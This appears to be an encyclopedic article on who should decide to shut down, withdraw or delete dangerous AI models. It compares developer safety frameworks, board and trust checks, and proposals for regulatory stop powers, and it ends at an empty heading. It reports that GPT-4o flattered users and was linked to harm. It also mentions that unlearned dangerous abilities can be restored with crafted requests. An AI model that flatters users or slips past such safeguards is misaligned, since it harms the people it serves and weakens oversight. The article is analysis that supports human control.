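# Pressure on developers to shut down or destroy dangerous AI models, and who should decide

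## What shutting down or destroying an AI model involves

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a program that acquires its abilities through training on large amounts of data. When a model turns out to be dangerous, its developer's options range from blocking a few users to erasing every copy. People disagree about who should make that choice, because a model can be both dangerous and valuable, and the people it endangers are often not the ones who would lose from a shutdown.

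Claude Mythos Preview, which the American developer Anthropic announced in April 2026, is such a model. It finds flaws in software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced a programme for its defensive use, the model found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. It also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to take complete control of a machine. Knowing about a flaw lets defenders repair it, but also lets attackers use it to break in. Anthropic decided against general release and gave access to roughly 50 organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by June. According to Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand*,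 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, shipped 271 extra fixes in a single release with the model's help. All these figures come from the company that sells the model. Even if they overstate its abilities, switching the model off would take a working tool from defenders as well as from any attacker who got hold of it.

### Weights, and where the copies are

An AI model is mainly a large file of numbers, called weights, which are produced by training. A computer uses them to turn a user's question into an answer. The largest version of Galactica, a model for scientific work that Meta released in 2022, has 120 billion weights, according to Meta's public download page, *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)*. At two bytes each, they take up about 240 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, takes months and a great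 many specialised computers, but copying the weights is an ordinary file transfer. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model, even without the developer's consent.

The developer keeps the original weights, along with backups and versions saved during training. Most customers of a commercial model never receive the weights. They send requests over the internet and get answers back, often from computers the developer doesn't own. Mythos Preview, for instance, is available through Anthropic's own service and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a framework for responding to dangerous models already in service, points out that most large-scale use of AI runs on machines that cloud firms own. Those firms may therefore also be able to take a model out of use, as far as contracts and technical permissions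 allow.

Governments also keep secrets on networks that have no connection to the public internet. A developer that installs a model on such a network may be unable to monitor the model or send it commands. Ending its use would then require the cooperation of the officials in charge.

Downloaded copies are the hardest to shut down. A developer cannot recall a stolen copy or an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download. O'Brien and colleagues limited their framework to models whose developer or another supplier still controls access, and called their measures largely unenforceable for other models. As a partial remedy, they noted that a cloud company can identify stolen or open copies on its own machines and turn them off. This does not affect copies on private machines.

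### From restriction to deletion

O'Brien and colleagues sorted the possible responses into limits on who may use a model, how often, with which functions and for which purposes, and finally shutdown. These responses apply to models already in service. A developer can also act earlier, by shelving a finished model or halting training. The table lists the actions in rough order of severity. Its speeds are estimates that assume the person giving the order has the authority to give it.

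| Act | Who can carry it out | How fast | Can it be undone? | What danger remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting users or functions | Developer; cloud firm, for copies it hosts | Seconds if automatic, otherwise hours or days | Yes, at once | Misuse by approved users; ways round the filters |
| Withdrawal | Developer; cloud firm, for copies it hosts | Minutes to hours; longer if customers need a substitute | Yes, while the weights exist | Internal use, theft, copies held by others |
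| Shelving | Developer | At once | Yes, by releasing the model | Internal use, theft |
| Halting training | Developer; owner of the computers | Minutes | Yes, from the last saved state | The model as it stands; models already in service |
| Returning to an earlier training state | Developer, if it saved one | Hours, plus time for testing | Yes, if the developer keeps the later weights | The same fault in the earlier state |
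| Deletion | Each holder, for its own copies | Quick for one copy, slow for all backups | Only by training the model again | Copies held by others; knowledge of how to build it |

Restriction is the mildest measure because some people can still use the model. A developer can ban particular users or admit only those on a list, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. In October 2026 Anthropic refined this arrangement into three tiers of access for security professionals. A developer can also limit the model's functions by allowing fewer requests an hour, preventing customers from training it further, or adding a filter that blocks dangerous answers. O'Brien and colleagues thought such a filter should work automatically where a model might describe how to design a new pathogen, since the damage is done once the text reaches the user.

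Developers can also try to remove a dangerous ability from the weights themselves, a technique called machine unlearning. This suppresses the ability in most situations, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a research review by Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), reports that attackers can easily restore it with crafted requests or some further training. A developer that relies on unlearning therefore still has to control who gets the weights.

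Withdrawal takes a released model out of service for some or all users while its holder keeps the weights. A withdrawn model can return to service by accident. Microsoft put a chatbot named Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and removed it within 16 hours because of its offensive posts. The company said it would bring Tay back only when it was confident it could anticipate malicious users. Days later, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft accidentally re-released the bot during a test, and Tay began posting about drugs before it went offline again.

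Meta shut down the public demonstration of its Galactica model after three days, which spared casual users some false answers but did not recall any copies of the model. Meta had promoted Galactica as able to summarise papers and solve mathematical problems, and took the demonstration down on 17 November 2022 after an outcry over plausible but false answers, as VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) recounts. *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) reproduces the team's statement that it had "paused the demo for now" and that researchers could still have the models. The weights are still on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, where Meta's page for the largest version lists 701 downloads in a month.

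Withdrawing Tay and Galactica caused little disruption because, as O'Brien and colleagues explained, few other products had come to depend on them in so short a time. They warned that as more customers build a model into their products and use it for more sensitive work, shutting it down will cause more disruption and, in some industries, put lives at risk. Customers and shareholders will then press harder against a shutdown, and the developer will be less willing to act. O'Brien and colleagues recommend preparing substitutes in advance, such as an older model, conventional software or human operators, and writing the right to withdraw a model into customers' contracts.

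The history of GPT-4o, a model behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, supports part of this warning. OpenAI withdrew it in August 2025, after reports of psychotic episodes among users, and replaced it with GPT-5. Users protested so strongly that the company soon restored it for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*). OpenAI ended access in February 2026, when by its own account only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day (quoted in Dupré 2026, *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire "Reckless" Model Linked to Deaths*). Many of the protesters were emotionally attached to the chatbot, whereas a hospital or a power company would depend on a model in a different way, so the case offers little evidence about critical industries. It is also hard to classify as either a withdrawal for safety or a retirement, the ordinary end of service for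 an older model. OpenAI's official reason was declining traffic, but The Decoder, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that officials said in internal meetings that they found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain.

A developer avoids most of these drawbacks if it shelves a model, deciding not to release it but keeping the weights, because no customer has come to rely on it yet. OpenAI did this with GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, as Pearl reported in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (2026). But shelving does not by itself end internal use, meaning the developer's own use of an unreleased model. Ziosi and colleagues observed that the most advanced systems often go into internal use first, and that far less is known about how companies decide on this than about public releases. Outsiders who learn that a developer has shelved a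 model cannot tell from that whether anyone is still running it.

Halting training, temporarily or permanently, stops a model from becoming more capable. The developer saves the weights at intervals, so it can resume later, and loses mainly time and the use of expensive computers. OpenAI suspended development of its most advanced models in September 2026 because it doubted that it had adequate safeguards against unwanted behaviour, according to Infostart's *Leállították az új AI bevezetését, ijesztő dolgok derültek ki* (2026), a Hungarian news report. That November, Anthropic took the milder step of delaying pretraining, the long first phase of training, of its next model. Wright (2026) reported in *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl* that the delay would last at least six weeks and was meant to improve the security of the company's weights and the model's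 alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its makers intend. Halting or delaying training does not affect models already in service.

A developer can also use the saved versions to return a model to an earlier training state, discarding what it has learned since. This helps if the fault arose late in training and the developer can tell when. Otherwise, the earlier state may have the same fault in a less visible form. O'Brien and colleagues raised the same problem about replacing a faulty model with its predecessor, and advised withdrawing the older versions too if nobody could be sure they were safe. If the developer keeps the later weights for study, someone could still steal the dangerous version.

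Deletion means erasing every copy of the weights that the holder controls. O'Brien and colleagues listed deletion and the physical destruction of equipment as forms of shutdown, and noted that there was little guidance on how to do this for AI models. The holder must track down backups, saved training states and copies at cloud firms, and an outsider has no simple way to confirm that none is left. Regulators have nevertheless ordered some companies to delete models. Deletion is attractive because nobody can steal an erased file or restore it when customers complain. But the staff still know how they built the model, and can build it again if the data and code survive.

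### Who presses for and against

Managers are responsible for both revenue and harm, and the two conflicted in the case of GPT-4o. According to The Decoder, which draws on *New York Times* reporting, an internal team warned that a planned update was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to flatter and agree with users. Managers overrode the warning because the update did well on measures of engagement. Staff can press for restraint in other ways too. OpenAI dropped plans for an erotic version of ChatGPT partly because employees were reluctant to build it and some investors worried about the consequences, according to InsideHook's *OpenAI Won't Proceed With Launch of Sexy Chatbot*, which relies on other outlets' reporting. Investors usually stand to lose money when a product closes, but lawsuits also cost them money.

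Customers disagree about shutting down a model, depending on what it did for them. One user told the *Wall Street Journal* that GPT-4o had talked him out of suicide and that "getting rid of it is evil". But the Human Line Project, a victims' support group, has collected roughly 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most of them involving GPT-4o. A California judge also consolidated 13 lawsuits over suicides, breakdowns and other harm among ChatGPT users. Campaigners may also want to shut down or destroy a model that has not yet hurt anyone, because of what it might do.

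When a company shuts down a model, its rivals gain customers, and O'Brien and colleagues feared that the least cautious firms would gain most. Wright reports that some critics ask whether Anthropic's safeguards also serve its competitive interests. Regulators can force a company to take a model offline, as a government did with Anthropic's Fable 5 in 2026. But governments also compete with one another. When leading American developers called for a slower pace that autumn, President Trump dismissed their warnings as a hoax, and China saw the calls as an attempt to hold back its own development, according to Infostart. Armed forces worry that a system they rely on could stop working because a private company has changed its mind.

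Part of the dispute is a conflict of interests, but the parties also disagree about who knows enough to decide. A developer's staff see the test results and usage records before anyone else. A government may know more about the attackers who want the model, and customers know best what would break without it. Being well informed does not make a party trustworthy, since the developer earns money from the model and the government may want it for its own purposes.

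They also disagree about what destroying a model would achieve. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it predicted that similar abilities would soon spread to others, perhaps including people with no commitment to safety. If so, deleting one model would delay the danger only for a limited time, and defenders would be without their tool throughout. Someone who expects rivals to take years, or who fears theft above all, will weigh the delay against the loss to defenders differently.

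Developers need to know who made the decision to shut down a model or keep it running if someone is to be held accountable afterwards, whether to people the model harmed while in service or to people harmed by its sudden removal. O'Brien and colleagues imagined a scenario in which the head of a security team shuts down a misbehaving model before dawn, while the chief executive is asleep, because the company's written plan allows it. That person has stop authority, the recognised power to halt training or use rather than only recommend a halt. The three researchers urged every developer to write down in advance who holds this power, but did not specify how to divide it.

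## The case for leaving the decision to the developer

A developer is usually the first to learn that its model is dangerous, because its staff test the model before anyone else can use it. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the most serious grade in its own rules, in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion only the night before, based on expert assessments and tests from the previous few days, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). An outside authority could hardly have known sooner. The developer can also act on such results at once, since it controls the training run, the user accounts and the filters. A public body would normally have to collect the evidence, check it and hear the company's reply before it gave an order.

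Developers also understand their models better than outsiders do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that the chance of disaster is not fixed. It depends on how carefully a company trains a model, how well it can inspect the model's workings, which safeguards it adds and whether it will hold the model back when something looks wrong. If he is right, the people who made those choices are also best able to judge whether a filter would solve a problem or the whole model has to be shut down. An authority that knows less about the model could restrict it too much or too little.

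A developer has a reason to avoid a needless stop, because it would lose revenue and perhaps its lead. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had nevertheless given up revenue, or large parts of its lead, at many points for the sake of its mission. In an exchange with Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, he gave examples including strict filters on biological questions, the delay of Mythos and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that such choices had been expensive, but thought that other considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them.

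The argument from cost is incomplete, because the developer bears the loss from a wrong stop but the public would suffer most of the harm from a wrong release, such as an epidemic or a wave of break-ins. A company that counted only its own losses would release too readily. Amodei answers that competition can reward caution as well as haste. He tells recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to mention it to the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies then take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is also drawing its rivals into a race for more powerful models. He considers even the best current practice badly inadequate, in which case copying it would not make the models safe enough.

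### Competition and free expression

Someone who distrusts AI companies may still trust politicians less with this decision. An official who can block a release can delay a new competitor while an established firm's product stays on sale, or be lenient with a company that has friends in government. Even an honest approval system would burden small firms most, because they have fewer staff to prepare the paperwork. Anthropic, which favours outside review, recommends exempting smaller developers for this reason.

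One argument against government control of releases is that it could threaten free expression. People ask language models about politics, religion and history, and a government with that control could press developers for answers it preferred in the name of safety. The public might never find out, because the company would make the changes itself before release. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met a standard of "ideological neutrality". That order covers the government's own purchases, where a buyer may reasonably set terms, but the same condition on releases would affect every user.

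These objections apply most strongly to a general power to approve or refuse models. They apply less to a power to stop a model only for measured dangers, such as help with biological weapons, if a court can review each order. They also do not show that the developer should decide alone. Amodei himself proposes legislation with compulsory testing, audits and limits on the pace of development, and Anthropic recommends in its policy that third parties judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. Both would supplement the developer's control with outside control once suitable institutions exist.

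In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) wanted that change sooner. They pointed out that makers of food and medicines are not allowed to be the sole judges of their own products' safety, and saw no good reason to treat AI differently.

### Who decides on paper

Most leading developers have published a safety framework, a set of rules on which dangers require which protections and when the company will stop developing or deploying a model. Anthropic issued the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, promised to publish such frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set in advance. These commitments were voluntary, and each company chose its own thresholds, although it was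 supposed to take advice from "trusted actors".

The table shows how three companies divide the decision. "Overrule" here refers only to a power inside the company, not to any that a court or government may have.

| Framework | What triggers action | Who advises | Who decides | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | A model that may have crossed a capability threshold, or is much more capable than those already assessed | Internal experts; outside reviewers in some cases | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board; in some cases the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve first |
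| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | "High" or "Critical" ability in a tracked field | Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff | Chief executive or a delegate | The board, including its Safety and Security Committee |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 version | An alert threshold set below a "critical capability level" | Safety teams, who write a case for release | An internal governance body | Google's ordinary management |

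At Anthropic, no single test result automatically triggers a stop. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), internal experts write a Risk Report every three to six months on the models in public use and the most dangerous models in internal use. They also publish a separate analysis when the company releases a significantly more capable model. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They inform the board and the Trust afterwards.

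That order changes if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends largely on the argument that its model adds little to the risks rivals already create. The board and the Trust must then both approve the report. The Trust can therefore veto some Risk Reports, but not every release, because Anthropic does not write a full report for each new model.

OpenAI ties its duties more closely to levels of danger. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model has "High" capability if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and "Critical" capability if it could open up unprecedented ones. According to an OpenAI statement quoted in All Global News' *OpenAI May Loosen AI Safeguards Amidst Competition*, a High model needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and a Critical model also needs them during development.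 The framework calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has worked out what protections a Critical model requires.

OpenAI acts before it has proof that a model has crossed a risk threshold. It announced that Astra might warrant a Critical rating because it could not rule it out. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company wrote that this evidence and a recent security incident had made its work on monitoring and containing models during training more urgent. A duty to act on doubt is stricter than one that requires proof, but the company still judges how much doubt is enough.

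Google DeepMind sets its alert thresholds below the dangerous, or "critical", level to give itself time to prepare. Google reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed such a threshold for cyberattacks, and that revised versions might reach the critical level within months. In response, it sped up its work on protections. Newman and colleagues welcomed the disclosure but called it "chilling" that Google alone had decided where the threshold lay, whether the model had crossed it and what to do next.

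### What Anthropic promised, and what it dropped

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to withdraw a model and delete its weights if protections failed, though only as a last resort. The promise appears in version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which grouped protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons needed ASL-3 protections. These were safeguards against misuse by customers and security against theft by most attackers other than states.

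If Anthropic could not provide ASL-3 protections immediately, it would first try interim measures, such as blocking some answers or moving the weights to an isolated network. If these were inadequate against misuse, it would replace the model with a less capable one until the protections were ready. If they were inadequate against theft, it would delete the weights. It would also pause training of any equally capable model until its security met the standard.

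Anthropic expected to need the most severe steps rarely. It activated ASL-3 protections in May 2025 and later judged their cost reasonable, so its promise to delete weights was never seriously tested at that level. Anthropic had not yet specified the protections for the next level, which was meant for models useful to state weapons programmes.

The promise also had an exception that allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if a rival reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. The rationale was that Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. If it lowered its requirements, it would acknowledge the overall danger, including its own contribution, and press the American government to regulate.

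Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made rivals' behaviour central to the policy rather than an exception. Anthropic kept its reporting channels for staff, its existing ASL-3 protections and the final say of the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. It also kept a list of dangerous capabilities, but the most demanding protections against them became recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. It dropped the clauses on withdrawal and deletion, along with the general commitment to pause that, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, had appeared in all the earlier versions. In their place Anthropic introduced Risk Reports, outside review in some cases, and a public list of safety goals on which it grades its own progress.

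Version 3.4 still contains two promises to delay. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay development and release until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, but only while it believes the lead is significant. If all its close competitors can make strong safety arguments, it will delay until it matches them. Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, which is when commercial pressure to continue would be greatest. Anthropic wrote only that it would "strongly consider" a pause in such cases.

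Both promises also cover only what Anthropic calls highly capable models, meaning those that could replace all of its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost or that dramatically accelerate AI progress. They would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but could not automate AI research. Anthropic commits to keeping its existing safeguards for such models, but it no longer promises to stop if those safeguards prove insufficient.

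In a post published with version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened its case for action by other companies and governments. The American government had come to favour growth and competitiveness over safety rules. Some of the protections needed at higher levels might also be impossible for one company to provide, and Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research institute, that judged security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". In the policy itself, Anthropic also argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

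Mowshowitz reports Calvin's charge that version 3 "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal commentary by a member of Anthropic's staff, concedes that the company has moved away from hard commitments, but notes that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might. The exception in version 2.2 confirms this. The revision still made a practical difference, because Anthropic previously had to stop unless it could justify an exception and may now continue in most circumstances if it explains why. The new position is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's Seoul commitment, unless the company defines an intolerable risk partly by what its competitors do.

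### Checks on the managers

In all three companies, the people who decide on a release are also responsible for the company's commercial success. OpenAI and Anthropic have each added a body meant to restrain those people. Such a body is more effective if it can stop a release itself than if it can only replace the directors who approve it, because replacing directors takes time and a model can do damage within hours.

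OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can require additional safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. OpenAI set out these powers in undertakings to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who reviewed the company's restructuring in October 2025. The committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and its chair may not sit on the commercial company's board. On questions of safety and security, the commercial company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

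The attorneys general supervise how OpenAI governs itself but do not judge individual models. The committee relies on the company's staff for information, and its power to halt releases does little about a model OpenAI uses only internally.

The OpenAI Foundation's full board appoints the directors of the commercial company and can remove them, and those directors can dismiss the chief executive. A board that disagreed with a release could therefore change the management, but that power can be hard to use, as OpenAI's board found in November 2023 when it dismissed Sam Altman and took him back within days.

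Anthropic's main check is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic designed it in 2023 to elect a growing share of the directors and eventually a majority. The Trust can therefore influence who manages the company, but it has no general power to stop a release. Under version 3.4 of the policy, the trustees receive regular briefings, can ask for an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the choice of reviewers. Anthropic added these powers in April 2026. The trustees can directly block a decision only when Anthropic's case for it depends largely on comparison with its rivals. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who normally makes the decision with the chief executive, also interprets the policy and so could influence whether the Trust's approval is needed.

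Anthropic went public in November 2026. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested before the listing that this duty could lead some investors to value the shares at a discount. The duty gives directors a legal defence if they withhold a profitable model, but does not oblige them to withhold a dangerous one. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, which leaves out people whom a model might harm. In a listed company, shareholders need at most $2 million worth of shares to sue.

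Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The Trust's independence therefore depends on who owns the shares and how large that majority must be.

Managers of a listed company also see investors' reactions to a decision almost at once. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, from Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares fell below their issue price of $83 within weeks of the listing. Just before the listing, Anthropic announced that it had activated part of its safety policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of *Financial Times* reporting. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, also condemned the company for racing towards AI that can build its own successors.

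### What remains a matter of judgement

The frameworks give managers the most freedom where the evidence is unclear. Anthropic found that its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials with volunteers or trained staff could in principle settle the question, but they take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of a junior researcher, but it admitted in its public log of policy changes that such assessments had become more subjective than it would like.

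Definitions also leave room for judgment. In July 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research, one test of which is a doubling in the pace of AI progress. The revision specified that progress must actually accelerate, so the threshold would not count as crossed if AI tools only kept a slowing field moving at a steady pace. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help as they would have without it. That does not necessarily mean the threshold was close, because METR compared progress with and without AI, while Anthropic's test compares present progress with past progress.

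Even when the size of a risk is known, someone has to decide how much is acceptable. In established risk management, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk before it analyses a particular danger. Anthropic instead explains in each Risk Report why it believes the benefits justify the risks, without a fixed upper limit. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. One critic, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found it very unclear what level of assurance against misuse would satisfy that requirement.

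A company can also change its own rules. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments to its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust but does not need its consent. Between April and July 2026 the company revised version 3.0 of the policy four times. It described the changes in version 3.1 as mostly clarifications, but later revisions gave the Trust its powers over outside review and altered the thresholds for novel chemical and biological weapons and for automated research. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how it meets Californian and European requirements. Its Preparedness Framework also contains internal practices that go beyond those requirements, and the company can relax these practices without breaking the laws that the newer document addresses.

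The frameworks give the least guidance on models already in service when new evidence of danger appears. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to prepare and rehearse emergency procedures, including pauses in training and limits on access to a released model, but version 3.4 omits that commitment. Anthropic may still have such procedures, but the current policy does not require them or name anyone who could withdraw a model in an emergency without first consulting the chief executive.

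## The case for giving the decision to public authorities

A dangerous AI model can injure people who have never used it. If someone made a pathogen with a model's help, the people who caught the disease would have had no contract with the developer and no say in the release, and they could not have protected themselves by choosing a safer product. Economists call this an external cost. Governments usually limit such costs by law, because the buyer and the seller gain from the sale and neither bears the harm. In a democracy, the people at risk can also vote out a government that decides badly, but they have no vote on a developer's board.

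People harmed by AI can already sue. Amodei wants to keep that right, even against companies that have complied with every safety rule, but he does not think lawsuits alone can make AI safe. Zvi Mowshowitz agrees, because companies' incentives do not match the public interest. A company can lose no more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to guard against damage beyond that amount. The damage from an epidemic could exceed the value of even the largest developer.

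Companies that hold back on their own also risk falling behind competitors. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 at a "real competitive cost" and without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) warns that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. A law would impose the same delay on every company within its reach, and for that reason Amodei considers legislation the only way to ensure widespread compliance, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). An American law could not, however, stop a training run in China.

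### Powers to block, withdraw and halt

Officials who can only block a release act before any customer depends on the model, but they cannot control internal use or respond to dangers that emerge later. If they can also order withdrawal, they can deal with those later dangers, but withdrawing a model disrupts its customers.

A power to halt training takes effect earliest, and could stop a model before anyone had a chance to steal or misuse it. It is also the hardest to use well, because the regulator would have to judge an unfinished model, mostly from the developer's private tests, and the developer would have good reason to play down a worrying result.

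These powers are of little use in an emergency if nobody has planned how to carry out an order. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, a proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, calls for procedures that would let companies and governments quickly shut down advanced AI, whether it is in training or already in use. Under the proposal, a regulator with evidence of an imminent emergency could stop several companies' systems at once. A national leader who learned that a system trained with a certain amount of computing power was catastrophically dangerous would alert leaders of other countries, who could then shut down any system trained with a similar amount.

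ControlAI also proposes a drill in which all advanced AI services would go offline for five minutes every six months, with penalties for companies that did not take part. This would show whether the right people could be reached and which customers had no substitute, but not whether anyone could switch off a stolen copy. A further weakness of the international version is that computing power is only a rough guide to danger. An order that applied to every system above a certain size would stop many harmless models and miss a small one specialised in something dangerous.

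### Amodei's proposals of June and November 2026

Until 2026 Anthropic mainly supported laws that required developers to disclose their safety practices. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published that June, Amodei explained that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so early legislation might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real dangers. He thought that Mythos Preview's ability to find software flaws had ended this uncertainty for cyberattacks, and that biological risks might soon follow.

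Amodei based his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft. Qualified third parties would test every AI model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The testers could be officials or private organisations that the government authorised and inspected. If a model presented an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse its release. He wanted to limit this power to the four dangers and add protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

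The rules proposed in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and only if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. Anthropic acknowledged that the power to block a model would go beyond existing law and the bills then before Congress. Developers would also have to report serious security incidents within 15 days, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

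The June proposals dealt with deployment. On 30 November, in a second essay on pacing the frontier, Amodei set out five principles for legislation, and extended government control to training and internal use. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report, summarises them:

- Developers would assess a new frontier model's risks before they trained it or used it internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
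- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test and audit models. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the authorities could block its release, training or internal use through a defined procedure.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies.
- A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before it used a much more capable model to improve the next generation. The responsible agency could extend the wait.
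- The authorities could stop the training or deployment of a model that reached a set level of ability without matching protections.

The waiting period addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors without human involvement. It would give people time to study a new model before that model helped build another. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

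The fifth principle changes what officials would have to prove. In June, they could act once an assessment had found an unacceptable risk. In November, Amodei proposed that an agency set capability thresholds and the protections required at each. The agency could then stop a model that lacked those protections without showing that the model posed an imminent risk, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). This resembles the promise that Anthropic dropped from its own policy in February, except that a public body would enforce it against every American competitor.

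Amodei considers a general pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might overtake democratic ones. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, thinks Amodei's plan is far too weak. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Mowshowitz supports much of Amodei's plan but doubts that its tests and audits would have much effect. He points out that the leading developers already test their models before release, and that an unwilling company could write a risk report that met the requirements without revealing much.

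### OpenAI's proposed limit on superintelligence

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Amodei's main concern is models without adequate protections, but Altman and Brockman argued that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if people could no longer understand it. They said the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved.

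They also proposed that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each in a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, the main test would be whether people can still monitor the model. OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower figure is better. Companies could compare their models' perplexity only if they used the same test text and adjusted for how each model divides it up. Perplexity also doesn't measure whether a model could make a weapon or would comply with a request to make one.

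Altman and Brockman wrote that laboratories alone should not decide how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, according to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026). They also argued, in a passage quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, that shared standards would keep cautious companies from falling behind, though interpreting the standards would take some judgment. Neither of their two principles specifies who would make that judgment or who could stop a company that disagreed. Their proposal is therefore less definite than Amodei's about who should decide.

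### What existing law allows

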